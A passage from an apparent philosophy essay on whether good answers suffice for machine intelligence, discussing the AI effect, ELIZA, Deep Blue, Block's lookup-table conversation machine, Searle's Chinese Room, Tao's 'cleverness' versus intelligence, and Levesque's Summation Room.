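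The comparison with colour seems weakest on that last condition. Turing thought that a machine stops looking intelligent once we learn its rules, whereas a tomato still looks red after we learn the physics of light. On Proudfoot's reading, then, knowing how the machine works must make someone a worse judge of its intelligence, which is strange because knowledge improves our judgement of most things.

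Other scholars think Turing meant something simpler. Peter Millican reads "emotional" as a warning to guard against prejudice when we judge intelligence. Turing's 1948 sentences fit this reading as well as Proudfoot's, because they describe how people judge without settling whether their reactions help to make a thing intelligent. Proudfoot's strongest evidence is the design of the game, which makes better sense if the judge's reaction matters in its own right. But an experimenter worried about prejudice would also have hidden the players.

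If our estimate of a machine falls when we learn its method, the fall does not count against the machine on a behaviourist view, or on Proudfoot's or Millican's reading of Turing. A behaviourist would say that the estimate should stay the same because the behaviour has. On Proudfoot's reading, the judge no longer meets the conditions for judging, and on Millican's, prejudice is again affecting the judgement.

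### The AI effect

In the 1950 paper, Turing complained that describing how a machine might do a task rarely impresses anyone, because people think the method, "whatever it may be, for it must be mechanical", is "really rather base". People now call this the AI effect, the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine does it or people understand the method.

In *Can Machines Think*, an early reply to Turing, the philosopher Wolfe Mays explained the resistance differently. He thought we balk at the phrase "machines can think" because we already take "machine" to mean something without intelligence or consciousness. If he was right, the resistance comes partly from the word itself, and people should lower their estimate of the machine as soon as they hear that one is involved, before they learn how it works. Turing's explanation predicts a further drop in their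 estimate when they do learn. Experiments on how people rate machine work can separate these two effects, but the history of the AI effect usually mixes them.

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described ELIZA, a conversation program, in 1966. It came to seem less impressive mainly because its method was explained. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, matched the sentence against a template and rearranged the pieces. One template looked for "you", then some words, then "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program put the word in between into a stock phrase and replied "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it might ask the user to go on. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can claim to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid.

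Weizenbaum wrote that once somebody explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and it turns out to be a collection of procedures, each quite easy to follow. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one reserved for curios. Weizenbaum wanted readers to reassess ELIZA in this way, and said that few programs needed it more.

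He was right about ELIZA, and a supporter of the results view can agree with him. The program applies its template whatever the middle word is, so it would answer "It seems that you Tuesday me" with "What makes you think I Tuesday you". Anyone who knows the rule can predict this failure, and Turing's examiner would discover it within minutes. The explanation lowered people's estimate because it let them predict results they had not yet seen. The case would be different if someone explained a program, found no such failures and still thought less of it.

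People who know that something is a program may still respond to it as they would to a person. In a 1976 book, Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

The most quoted summary of the AI effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. It is usually given as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler wrote in his *CV* that what he said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

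Tesler's own version is about the concept of intelligence and why people keep narrowing it, while the misquotation is about the name of a research field, and someone could accept it without thinking that anyone is prejudiced against machines. Pamela McCorduck described both processes in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. She wrote that each time someone got a computer to do something, such as play good draughts, many critics said that it wasn't thinking. She also observed that successful programs soon became ordinary business tools, which left AI researchers with the unsolved problems. This second process makes the field look like a string of failures, but it can happen without anyone changing their mind about what intelligence is.

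### Deep Blue

Chess is the best-documented case, because people said beforehand what a machine's win would mean. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes be too bored to play.

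In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It chose most of its moves by searching through each move it could make, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, then scoring the positions at the end of these lines. It assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for Deep Blue. Suppose that move A allows two replies, worth +3 and −1 to the program, and move B allows two, worth +1 and 0. Move A could lead to +3, but a good opponent will choose the reply worth −1, so the program plays B, which guarantees at least 0. The assumption also saves work, because if the program has already evaluated B, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, without looking at any others.

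Special chips let Deep Blue examine between 100 and 200 million positions a second, but it could not follow every line to the end of the game. Newman had pointed out in 1952 that a program to do that would take an hour or two to write and billions of years to run. Deep Blue therefore depended on scoring rules that covered about 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king. Its makers had tuned these rules with the help of grandmasters. Deep Blue also looked up some of its moves in stored openings and a database of endings with very few pieces, and worked out the rest.

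Kasparov himself was ambivalent. He had beaten an earlier version in 1996 but lost the first game, in which the computer gave up a pawn for no immediate return. He wrote in *Time* magazine that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. Then he learned that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back, so it had not made a real sacrifice. He asked whether a move is intelligent if a computer makes it for completely different reasons from his.

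In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and strengthened its position instead. This looked so unlike a computer that Kasparov suspected a human player of helping it, which IBM denied. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* that Kasparov's team took a baffling late move in the first game, which Kasparov won, as a sign of very deep calculation. In Silver's account, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, explained that a bug had made the program choose the move at random. If that is right, a world champion imagined intelligence in a random move because he could not see where it came from, much as we would expect from Turing's report.

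Estimates of what the chess machine had achieved fell quickly. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* in February 1996, just after the first match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that it was possible to play chess without deep thinking, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings. After the 1997 match John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that the machine needed vastly more computation than a human player and took this as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence. Twenty years later Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

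These are the published opinions of a few prominent people, not a survey. None of them disputed the result. Hofstadter lowered his estimate of chess as a sign of thought, but his estimate of Kasparov did not change.

### Prejudice, or a lesson about chess?

Hofstadter's defenders can say that he changed his mind because he learned something, not because of the AI effect. Until the 1990s every player of world-championship strength was a person, and people who play superb chess can also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new game. It was natural to suppose that great chess required considerable general ability. Deep Blue showed that it does not, since the machine could do almost nothing else, so anyone who had treated great chess as evidence of general ability was right to stop.

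Probability theory makes the point more exact. Let G mean that a player has general ability, and C that it plays championship chess. Then

odds(G given C) = odds(G) × Pr(C given G) / Pr(C given not G)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we think a future machine has a 10 per cent chance of possessing general ability (odds of 1 to 9), and that a machine with general ability would have an even chance of mastering chess. If we believe that a machine without it would master chess only once in a thousand times, a win at chess multiplies the odds by 500 and raises the probability of general ability to about 98 per cent. If we then discover that narrow search methods also work half the time, the multiplier falls to 1 and a win leaves the probability at 10 per cent. The machine has still won, but the win is no longer evidence of general ability. Hofstadter could also consistently keep his estimate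 of Kasparov unchanged, because no human plays chess by examining 100 million positions a second.

I find this objection convincing as far as it goes.

Deep Blue's narrowness explains why a win at chess stopped counting as evidence of other abilities, but it gives no reason to deny that Deep Blue was good at chess. On the results view, Deep Blue deserves full credit for that.

The other part of the reply is about the pattern of revisions. A single revision can be a discovery about one task. But if people make the same revision after every success, whatever the task or method, the details of the task can't be their reason. A person who follows Tesler's rule knows in advance that the next success will not count, and so learns nothing from it.

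We can test whether someone's stated reason for lowering their estimate of a result is the real one by seeing whether their estimate rises when that reason no longer applies. Many people said that Deep Blue's play was mere brute force. In 2018 DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, the leading conventional program, which it defeated. Anyone who had objected only to the amount of searching should have thought more highly of AlphaZero's chess, and Kasparov did praise its style. Critics who instead found a new reason to dismiss it had probably not been objecting to brute force.

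The lesson about chess also supports Turing's choice of test. He noted that many people favoured chess as the place for machines to start competing with human intellect, but in his 1950 game the judge may ask about anything. A program built for one task will fail as soon as the judge changes the subject. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, which was a good reason not to infer general ability from its victory. That objection does not apply to a language model that can discuss a sonnet, correct a program and explain a chess opening. A critic who accepts that such a model answers new questions well, but still denies that it understands them, has to object to how it arrives at its answers.

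## The view that right answers are not enough

The method view holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. The American philosophers Ned Block and John Searle came up with the best-known examples of machines that give good answers without thinking. People often cite them together, but they disagree about what such a machine lacks. Block thinks some methods of producing good answers involve no intelligence, so we need to know which method a machine uses. Searle thinks running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program does.

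### Block's conversation machine

Block called the method view "psychologism" in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). On his version, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even if one were fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, so even a slow student counts.

Block tried to improve the view that good answers are enough before attacking it. He dropped Turing's judge, because a suspicious judge might reject a thinking machine for its machine-like style, and a gullible one might accept ELIZA. He assumed instead, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds. He also judged systems by what they can do rather than what they tend to do, since a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, is able to reply sensibly but doesn't. On the improved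 view, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

This version survives the usual objections to behaviourism. Philosophers had pointed out, for example, that a perfect actor could behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. It is hard to see how anyone could reply intelligently in every conversation without being intelligent, but Block imagined a machine that would do so.

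Suppose that the test lasts an hour. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in that time, and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so the number of possible typed conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists them all and keeps only those in which the machine's side makes sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers write what one particular person would say. Block suggests his aunt, whose nephew has brought her into the room to answer silly questions. The machine then works like this:

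1. The judge types a remark, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second line, B.
3. The judge types another remark, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth line.

It continues this way until the hour is over. Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, gives examples of the aunt's replies. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", she says to ask her nephew, the professor. If the judge then types a row of alternating x's and y's, she says that her nephew warned her about weird messages. The reply fits because the programmers wrote it for that point in that conversation.

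Block's machine is a lookup table whose entries are whole conversations. It would be far too big to build, but Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and he thinks one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute it.

Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. This is narrower than Lovelace's objection, because Block accepts that people could build an intelligent machine by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems. That machine's intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even though the parents did a lot to produce it.

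Block also compares the machine with a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible answers only if a sensible person at the other end hears the questions. Block's programmers never hear them, because they finished their work before the conversation began. The machine therefore has its own capacity to reply sensibly. The radio lacks this capacity, so only the machine is a counterexample to the improved view.

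### Jones and the two grandmasters

Critics might say that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what somebody can do. He replies with a story about a chess player called Jones, who plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. When the first grandmaster advances a pawn, Jones makes the same move against the second. He then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first, and so on, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone watching a single board would take Jones for a genius, but he got the method from a comic book. Block adds that, according to the philosopher Georges Rey, the story is true.

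Our opinion of Jones falls when we learn his method, and Block thinks it should. Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. A performance is poor evidence of the performer's intelligence to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's.

The moves are still as good as they were, but we now expect Jones to lose badly against a single grandmaster, with no second board to copy from. His results would eventually reveal the trick too, because if he wins on one board he loses on the other, so he always scores exactly one point out of two. A supporter of the results view can therefore explain what is wrong with Jones by pointing to what he can't do. The case shows that a limited performance can mislead us, but not that two systems could behave alike in every situation and still differ in intelligence, because Jones and a real grandmaster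 don't behave alike against a single opponent.

Block objects to the conversation machine's processing, though the story can wrongly suggest that he objects to where its replies came from. He denies this in a footnote, where he imagines that a cosmic accident, with no programmers involved, produced exactly the same machine. Its replies would not echo anyone's intelligence, but he would still call it unintelligent because its processing is "of the most elementary sort".

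This distinction matters for judging language models, which learned from text that people wrote. Someone who dismisses a model for that reason alone objects to where its abilities came from. Block's argument supports that objection only if the model also does little more than find and repeat what it has stored.

### Martians and the missing definition

Block denies that he is prejudiced in favour of human ways of thinking. He imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as people do. We learn their languages and enjoy their films, and they write for our journals. Then psychologists from both planets compare their findings and discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours.

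To explain how this could happen, Block describes two ways to build a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences. One applies its rules of inference directly to the English. The other first translates the sentences into an artificial language that makes their logical form obvious, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. If Martians and people differed through a whole series of choices like this, Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians are intelligent. On his view, a machine that reads its replies from a giant table is not intelligent, but intelligent beings need not all use the same method.

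Block is not sure what he would say if people turned out to work like the conversation machine. On one theory of what the word "intelligence" refers to, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent. But he thinks the evidence from psychology is overwhelmingly against people working this way, and so is common sense. Readers can easily think of replies to his arguments, and nobody can seriously believe that someone recorded those replies long ago and put them in the readers' brains.

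Block has more trouble saying what the machine is missing. He says it lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, perhaps something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and he admits he wishes he could say more about what this richness is. He argues in his defense that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

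That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers. It helps much less with a system that is neither a giant table nor much like a person, just as knowing that paper clips are not alive doesn't tell us whether viruses are.

Richness can't simply mean doing a lot of processing, either. Block imagines a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It would do far more calculation than the conversation machine, yet he is inclined to think it isn't intelligent. He admits that his case for this is incomplete. He also doubts that all unintelligent machines that could pass the Turing test would share some interesting kind of processing. His argument gives us a good reason to ask how a system works, but no general rule for deciding which ways of working would rule out intelligence.

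### Ben-Yami's objection

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees with Block that the conversation machine lacks intelligence but disagrees about why. He argues that it lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, Block has not shown that inner processes matter to whether something is intelligent, and his example supports a form of behaviourism. Ben-Yami sides with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

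The machine's replies would not cover anything that happened after the programmers finished, and they would run out when the hour was up. Block answered both objections in 1981. He argued that an intelligent person can be ignorant of the news, and that the programmers could imitate someone who had been on a desert island for twenty-five years. A bigger table could keep the conversation going for longer, and people have a limit too, since few could get through a Turing test that lasted ninety years.

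A critic can answer that the reasons people stop don't help Block. People get tired, run out of memory or die, but nothing in the way they understand a sentence limits how many sentences they can handle, whereas the table stops because it runs out of entries. In linguists' terms, the two systems might match in performance, which is what a system does under test conditions, but differ in competence, which is what it could do without obstacles such as fatigue or limited memory.

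Block readily accepts this difference. But he points out that to describe it, the critic has to separate the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist is not supposed to appeal to inner mechanisms. This is a good reply to a strict behaviourist. But someone who only wants to know whether a system will keep answering well could still use behaviour as evidence, by giving the system longer and stranger tests.

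Block and Ben-Yami therefore agree that the machine is unintelligent but disagree about whether its replies would show this. If they would, Block was wrong to assume that a table could behave exactly as an intelligent being would. If no replies could show it, the machine's behaviour can't be our reason for calling it unintelligent, and Block's conclusion looks right. The first case is much more common with machines we can actually test, since a system that relies on stored answers usually fails when the questions go beyond them.

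### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle was arguing against a claim about real programs. In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most readers would say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer because they contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

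Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this position "strong AI". He did not object to what he called "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese, and he is locked alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to the symbols that come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he sends back answers. Suppose the rules become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To the people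 outside, his answers in both languages seem equally good, but he understands only the English.

The man in Searle's room does the same job as the operator of Turing's chess-playing paper machine. Turing was interested in what the opponent in the other room would think, whereas Searle asks what the operator understands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

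1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle argues that a program deals only with the shapes of symbols, and the shapes don't determine what the symbols mean. A better program would only give the man more rules about shapes, so Searle thinks it wouldn't help. He also thinks it wouldn't help to put the computer in a robot with a camera and motors, because the man would receive extra symbols without knowing they came from a camera, and he still wouldn't know what any of them meant.

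If understanding only requires a grasp that carries over to unfamiliar cases, then Searle's Chinese room as a whole understands Chinese, because the thought experiment assumes that it answers as well as a native speaker. Searle thinks understanding also requires that whoever answers a question about hamburgers knows that the word refers to hamburgers.

### The systems reply

The most common objection to Searle's argument is the "systems reply", which holds that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stored Chinese symbols and the paper he uses for his working.

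Searle said he felt somewhat embarrassed even to answer this, because he found it so implausible that a person and some bits of paper could together understand what the person didn't. He answered by imagining that the man memorised all the rules and symbols and did all the work in his head. The man could then have his conversations outdoors. The whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system didn't understand it either.

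Block, one of the first to press the systems reply, thinks this answer fails. The man in the original room doesn't understand Chinese, but we can't infer from this that the system doesn't, just as we can't infer that a company has never sold uranium to North Korea because Bill, one of its employees, hasn't. Once the man memorises the rules, he has to imitate the other parts of the system in his head, so a second system might still be at work there, one that understands Chinese without his being aware of it.

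Block illustrates this by imagining the work as an office job. From nine to five the man follows the program, and if someone speaks to him in English, he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese. At five he goes back to being an ordinary English speaker. The Chinese system might plan to become a magician, but it could not act on that plan until the man returned to work. Block concludes that two intelligent systems share one body.

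The philosopher David Cole argues for a similar conclusion from the content of the answers. In examples of his given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people outside the room ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would reflect the beliefs and memories that the program supplied, and would not describe Searle. So if anyone understood the questions, it would not be Searle, and his failure to understand them would not show that nobody did.

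Searle objected that the two systems supposedly in his head are not alike. The part of him that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also said that the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe in a second system that understands is that the answers are right, and he was disputing whether right answers are enough. If we accept such a system, he said, we might have to say that a stomach understands things, because at some level of description it also processes information.

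Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that anything in the room understands Chinese. But he needs to prove that nothing does, and his only evidence is what the man would notice. People are unaware of most of what goes on in their own heads, so the man's report is weak evidence about a second system in his. The man's task is also hard to imagine realistically. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett stressed that a program able to pass any Turing test would be many orders of magnitude grander than any that existed at the time. The computer scientist Hector Levesque has since questioned whether anyone could memorise such a book of rules without learning something from it.

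### Where Block parts from Searle

Block's point is that machines can produce the same answers as people by following different principles. Searle said explicitly that this was not his point. For him, the differences between programs don't matter, because a person could follow any of them without understanding anything. Block thinks that some systems would be intelligent even if a person inside them did all the work by following rules for symbols. In his view, intelligence depends on how the system's states affect one another.

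Block and Searle both use Martians to show that they are not prejudiced, but Block's Martians process information differently from people, while Searle's have brains made of a different material. Searle accepts that his Martians might understand things, much as some chemical other than chlorophyll might be able to carry out photosynthesis. He claimed that a machine needs causal powers like the brain's to think, and that a program alone can't supply them. He never claimed that only people can think, or that no machine can, since he considered the brain a machine.

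Before judging either of the two multiplying networks that Bai and colleagues examined, Block would want to know what goes on inside it. For him, the network that forms and combines products of digits would have a better claim to intelligence than a printed card of answers. On Searle's view, neither network understands multiplication, and studying them further would not change that. Block could support the objection "it's just a lookup table", but someone who objects "it's just a program" would need Searle's argument.

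The two philosophers also differ on when our opinion of a machine should fall. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person if we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, whereas Block would want to know which program it was.

Block and Searle are also talking about somewhat different abilities. Block separates intelligence, which depends on what a system can do, from having thoughts about particular things, which he thinks depends partly on the system's history. Suppose particles in a swamp came together by chance to form an exact copy of your brain. If it were connected to suitable inputs and outputs, it could do arithmetic, so Block calls it arguably intelligent. But it could not think about the sculptor Bernini, because no information about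 him had ever reached it. So even if Searle is right that a program alone doesn't give symbols their meaning, it doesn't follow that a machine running one can't reason.

### Tao on cleverness and intelligence

The mathematician and Fields Medalist Terence Tao has described a similar disappointment with AI systems that he uses himself. In December 2025 he wrote on the social network Mastodon that he doubted current tools could reach "artificial general intelligence", but that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. By cleverness he means the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These means might involve chance or brute-force computation, be unreliable or impossible to interpret, or resemble tricks in the training data. He compared the result to a magic trick, because our awe can fade, or turn into technical respect, once we learn how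 the magician did it.

Tao claims that solving problems by such means does not amount to true intelligence, but that it works on a growing range of tasks, particularly when strict checks filter out the mistakes. The second claim could be true even if the first were false.

The comparison with magic fits the first claim better than the second. When we learn how a magician sawed someone in half, we learn that it never happened. But a proof that a machine found by brute force is still a proof. Learning how it was found might reasonably lower our opinion of the machine, but it gives us no reason to think the theorem is any less certain.

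The claim about method needs a clearer line between cleverness and intelligence, because mathematicians also borrow tricks from earlier papers, have hunches they can't explain and try things that fail. Tao drew a more useful one in March 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Web Directions' *Terence Tao*, a summary of the interview, describes cleverness as trial and error by brute force, and intelligence as cumulative and adaptive, building on what the solver has already understood. On this account, a machine should be judged by whether it uses what it learned from one attempt in the next, not by whether it borrowed an old trick.

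Human science also involves some trial and error. The first chapter of Patel's interview *Terence Tao* is titled "Kepler was a high temperature LLM", comparing the astronomer to a language model with its randomness turned up.

Tao has become more positive about how useful AI is. Nicholson (2026), in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*, recalls that in 2024 Tao compared working with an OpenAI model to advising a mediocre graduate student. By March 2026 Tao was calling current models "ready for primetime". Nicholson was writing on OpenAI's forum, and the company has an interest in repeating such praise. But Tao also told Wong, in *The Edge of Mathematics*, that he enjoyed reading some AI proofs and was learning from them, and that AI could do things human experts had dismissed.

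Many of Tao's other statements in 2026 are about what people learn from a proof. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports his view that mathematicians who work slowly towards a proof also gain expertise, discover new directions and record instructive dead ends. They can lose all of this when AI helps to produce the proof. At a symposium that spring, he said the right measure of success was whether someone could give a talk about a proof and take questions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). This resembles Turing's oral examination, but it tests whether people have understood the machine's work.

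He has since become more worried. According to OKDiario's *Los matemáticos avisan*, he warned at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that we may soon have an important result that is correct but that no human can understand or explain. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes an October lecture in which he said that further blind pursuit of problem-solving alone was now "actively harmful" to the long-term health of mathematics.

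This worry does not depend on whether machines are intelligent or merely clever. Mathematicians would learn little from a proof that nobody could follow, even if a truly intelligent machine produced it, but they might learn a lot from a short, clear proof that a machine had found by brute force.

Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that an internal OpenAI model had already "solved entire research programmes". He was talking about AI's effect on young researchers, not replying to Tao's post. But the results in a research programme usually build on one another, and Tao said cumulative work distinguishes intelligence from cleverness. If Pingali is right, the model may be intelligent by Tao's standard.

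This is one mathematician's judgement. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, cautioned in the same article that the proofs could still contain errors. Mathematicians could test Pingali's claim by checking whether the model's later proofs use ideas developed in its earlier ones.

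## Whether a lookup table could do the work

Block's conversation machine reads its replies from a stored list of sensible hour-long conversations. To estimate roughly how long that list would be, Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these also make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. Each of the 100 sentences could then be any of 10¹⁵, so the list would contain (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

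Each added sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations, which is known as a combinatorial explosion. Five sentences give 10⁷⁵ conversations, and six give 10⁹⁰, well over the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's figure for how many sentences make sense at each point is arbitrary, but it hardly matters. Even if only a thousand did, an hour of 100 sentences would allow 10³⁰⁰ conversations. A more economical version of Block's machine stores just one reply to each remark, but this doesn't help much. If the judge types half of the 100 sentences, the machine still has to have replies for 10⁷⁵⁰ different series of remarks.

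### What an impossible machine can refute

Block replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. A logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, just as a rhombus refutes the definition of a square as a figure with four equal sides, even if nobody ever draws one. Philosophers still use lookup tables this way. Pruss (2024) imagines a machine that lists what a woman called Alice would answer at every point in every possible interrogation, and grants that nobody could build it because its memory would need to be larger than the universe.

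The mere logical possibility of a lookup table that converses sensibly does not refute the claim that sensible conversation is good evidence of intelligence. Footprints on a beach are good evidence that somebody walked there, even though it is logically possible that the wind carved them. Turing was probably making this kind of claim about evidence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes an argument by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot that Turing's principle, that a machine which does well in the game thinks, only needed to be true in the actual world. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing's remarks in the 1952 radio discussion suggest that he would have answered the table objection by pointing to the practical limits on storage.

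Block also suggests that his machine might be physically possible after all. Perhaps matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. More practically, the programmers could restrict the test to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could also aim to do only as well as ordinary people, who misread sentences, get bored and ramble. A fairly small number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might then be enough. But Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

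McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, doubts they would postpone it for long. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and estimates that this allows about 10³⁶⁷ different inputs in a single turn. Over fifty exchanges, the table would need more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries. His total is much larger than Block's partly because the judge can type nonsense, and the table must include replies to that too.

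In one of McDermott's examples of a trick that saves space, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later. A pure table needs a separate set of continuations for every name the judge might have given. A program that stores the name and fetches it when the judge asks needs only one set. It is smaller because it keeps track of something the judge said instead of only reading out stored replies. McDermott thinks that anyone who used enough of these tricks to pass the test would have to do serious research on language and knowledge, and that the resulting program would no longer be trivial.

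### Levesque's Summation Room

Nobody knows what a rulebook for Chinese would contain, so it is hard to say what memorising Searle's rulebook would teach someone. Levesque, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), therefore replaces Chinese with addition. The person in his "Summation Room" can't add. People outside pass in twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person must use a book to return their sum.

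Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section and so on, and finds the sum printed at the last level. Levesque thinks it uncontroversial that this is not adding, just as phoning a friend for the answer would not be. If the person memorised Book A, observers would see someone think for a while and write down the right sum, but the person still wouldn't be adding. So Searle seems to be right that someone can produce the correct answers without having the ability.

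But Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, even though each list of twenty numbers fits easily on one page. Levesque generously assumes that the universe has 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, and even then each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. Leaving most of the book blank would not help, because if it contained only 10²⁰ of the sums, the chance of finding a randomly chosen list in it would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of digits, and instructions for carrying. To add 47, 85 and 69, the person starts with the right-hand column and a running total of 000:

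1. Adding the 7 makes the running total 007.
2. The table entry for 5 and 7 is 12, so the total becomes 012.
3. The table entry for 9 and 2 is 11. The person keeps the second 1 as the last digit and carries the first to the middle digit, where the entry for 1 and 1 is 02. The total is now 021.
4. The person writes down the final 1 and starts the left-hand column with the remaining 02, written as 002.
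5. Adding 4, 8 and 6 in the same way gives 006, then 014, then 020.
6. The person writes 020 in front of the 1, which makes 0201, or 201.

A book like Book A would need a million entries to add three two-digit numbers, and 100 million to add four. With Book B, adding a fourth number takes one more step in each column, and the table stays at 100 entries. Levesque claims that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add.

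### Getting the sums without adding

Even if Book A can't exist, some other book might produce the sums by a trick. Levesque rules out calculators and phone calls, since these get the answer from elsewhere, but he allows pencil, paper and very large memory aids. In Book C, the person has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The device needs 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered the most anyone could build at the time. The person uses it to add each number on the list to a running total, and follows further instructions for the digits that carry over.

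Levesque argues that this is an unusual way of adding. He compares it with using Book D, which has a hundred-by-hundred table for adding two columns at a time. A person using Book D finds 47 + 85 in one step, in effect doing arithmetic in base 100. A person using Book C does the same in base ten billion. A larger table lets the person look up larger pieces, but they still have to combine them.

If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single use of the device would be enough, but Levesque would not say that the person could add. One lookup doesn't show how to add a longer list. We credit the person who has learned Book B with being able to add because its instructions extend easily to lists of any length. Book A can't be extended this way because it has a fixed number of pages.

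His argument that no physically possible book can produce the sums without addition then has three steps:

1. No memory can hold the answers for all 10²⁰⁰ lists.
2. The person must therefore take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together.
3. If this procedure uses no other source of information, and works for any list or could easily be adapted to do so, then it is addition, however strange it looks.

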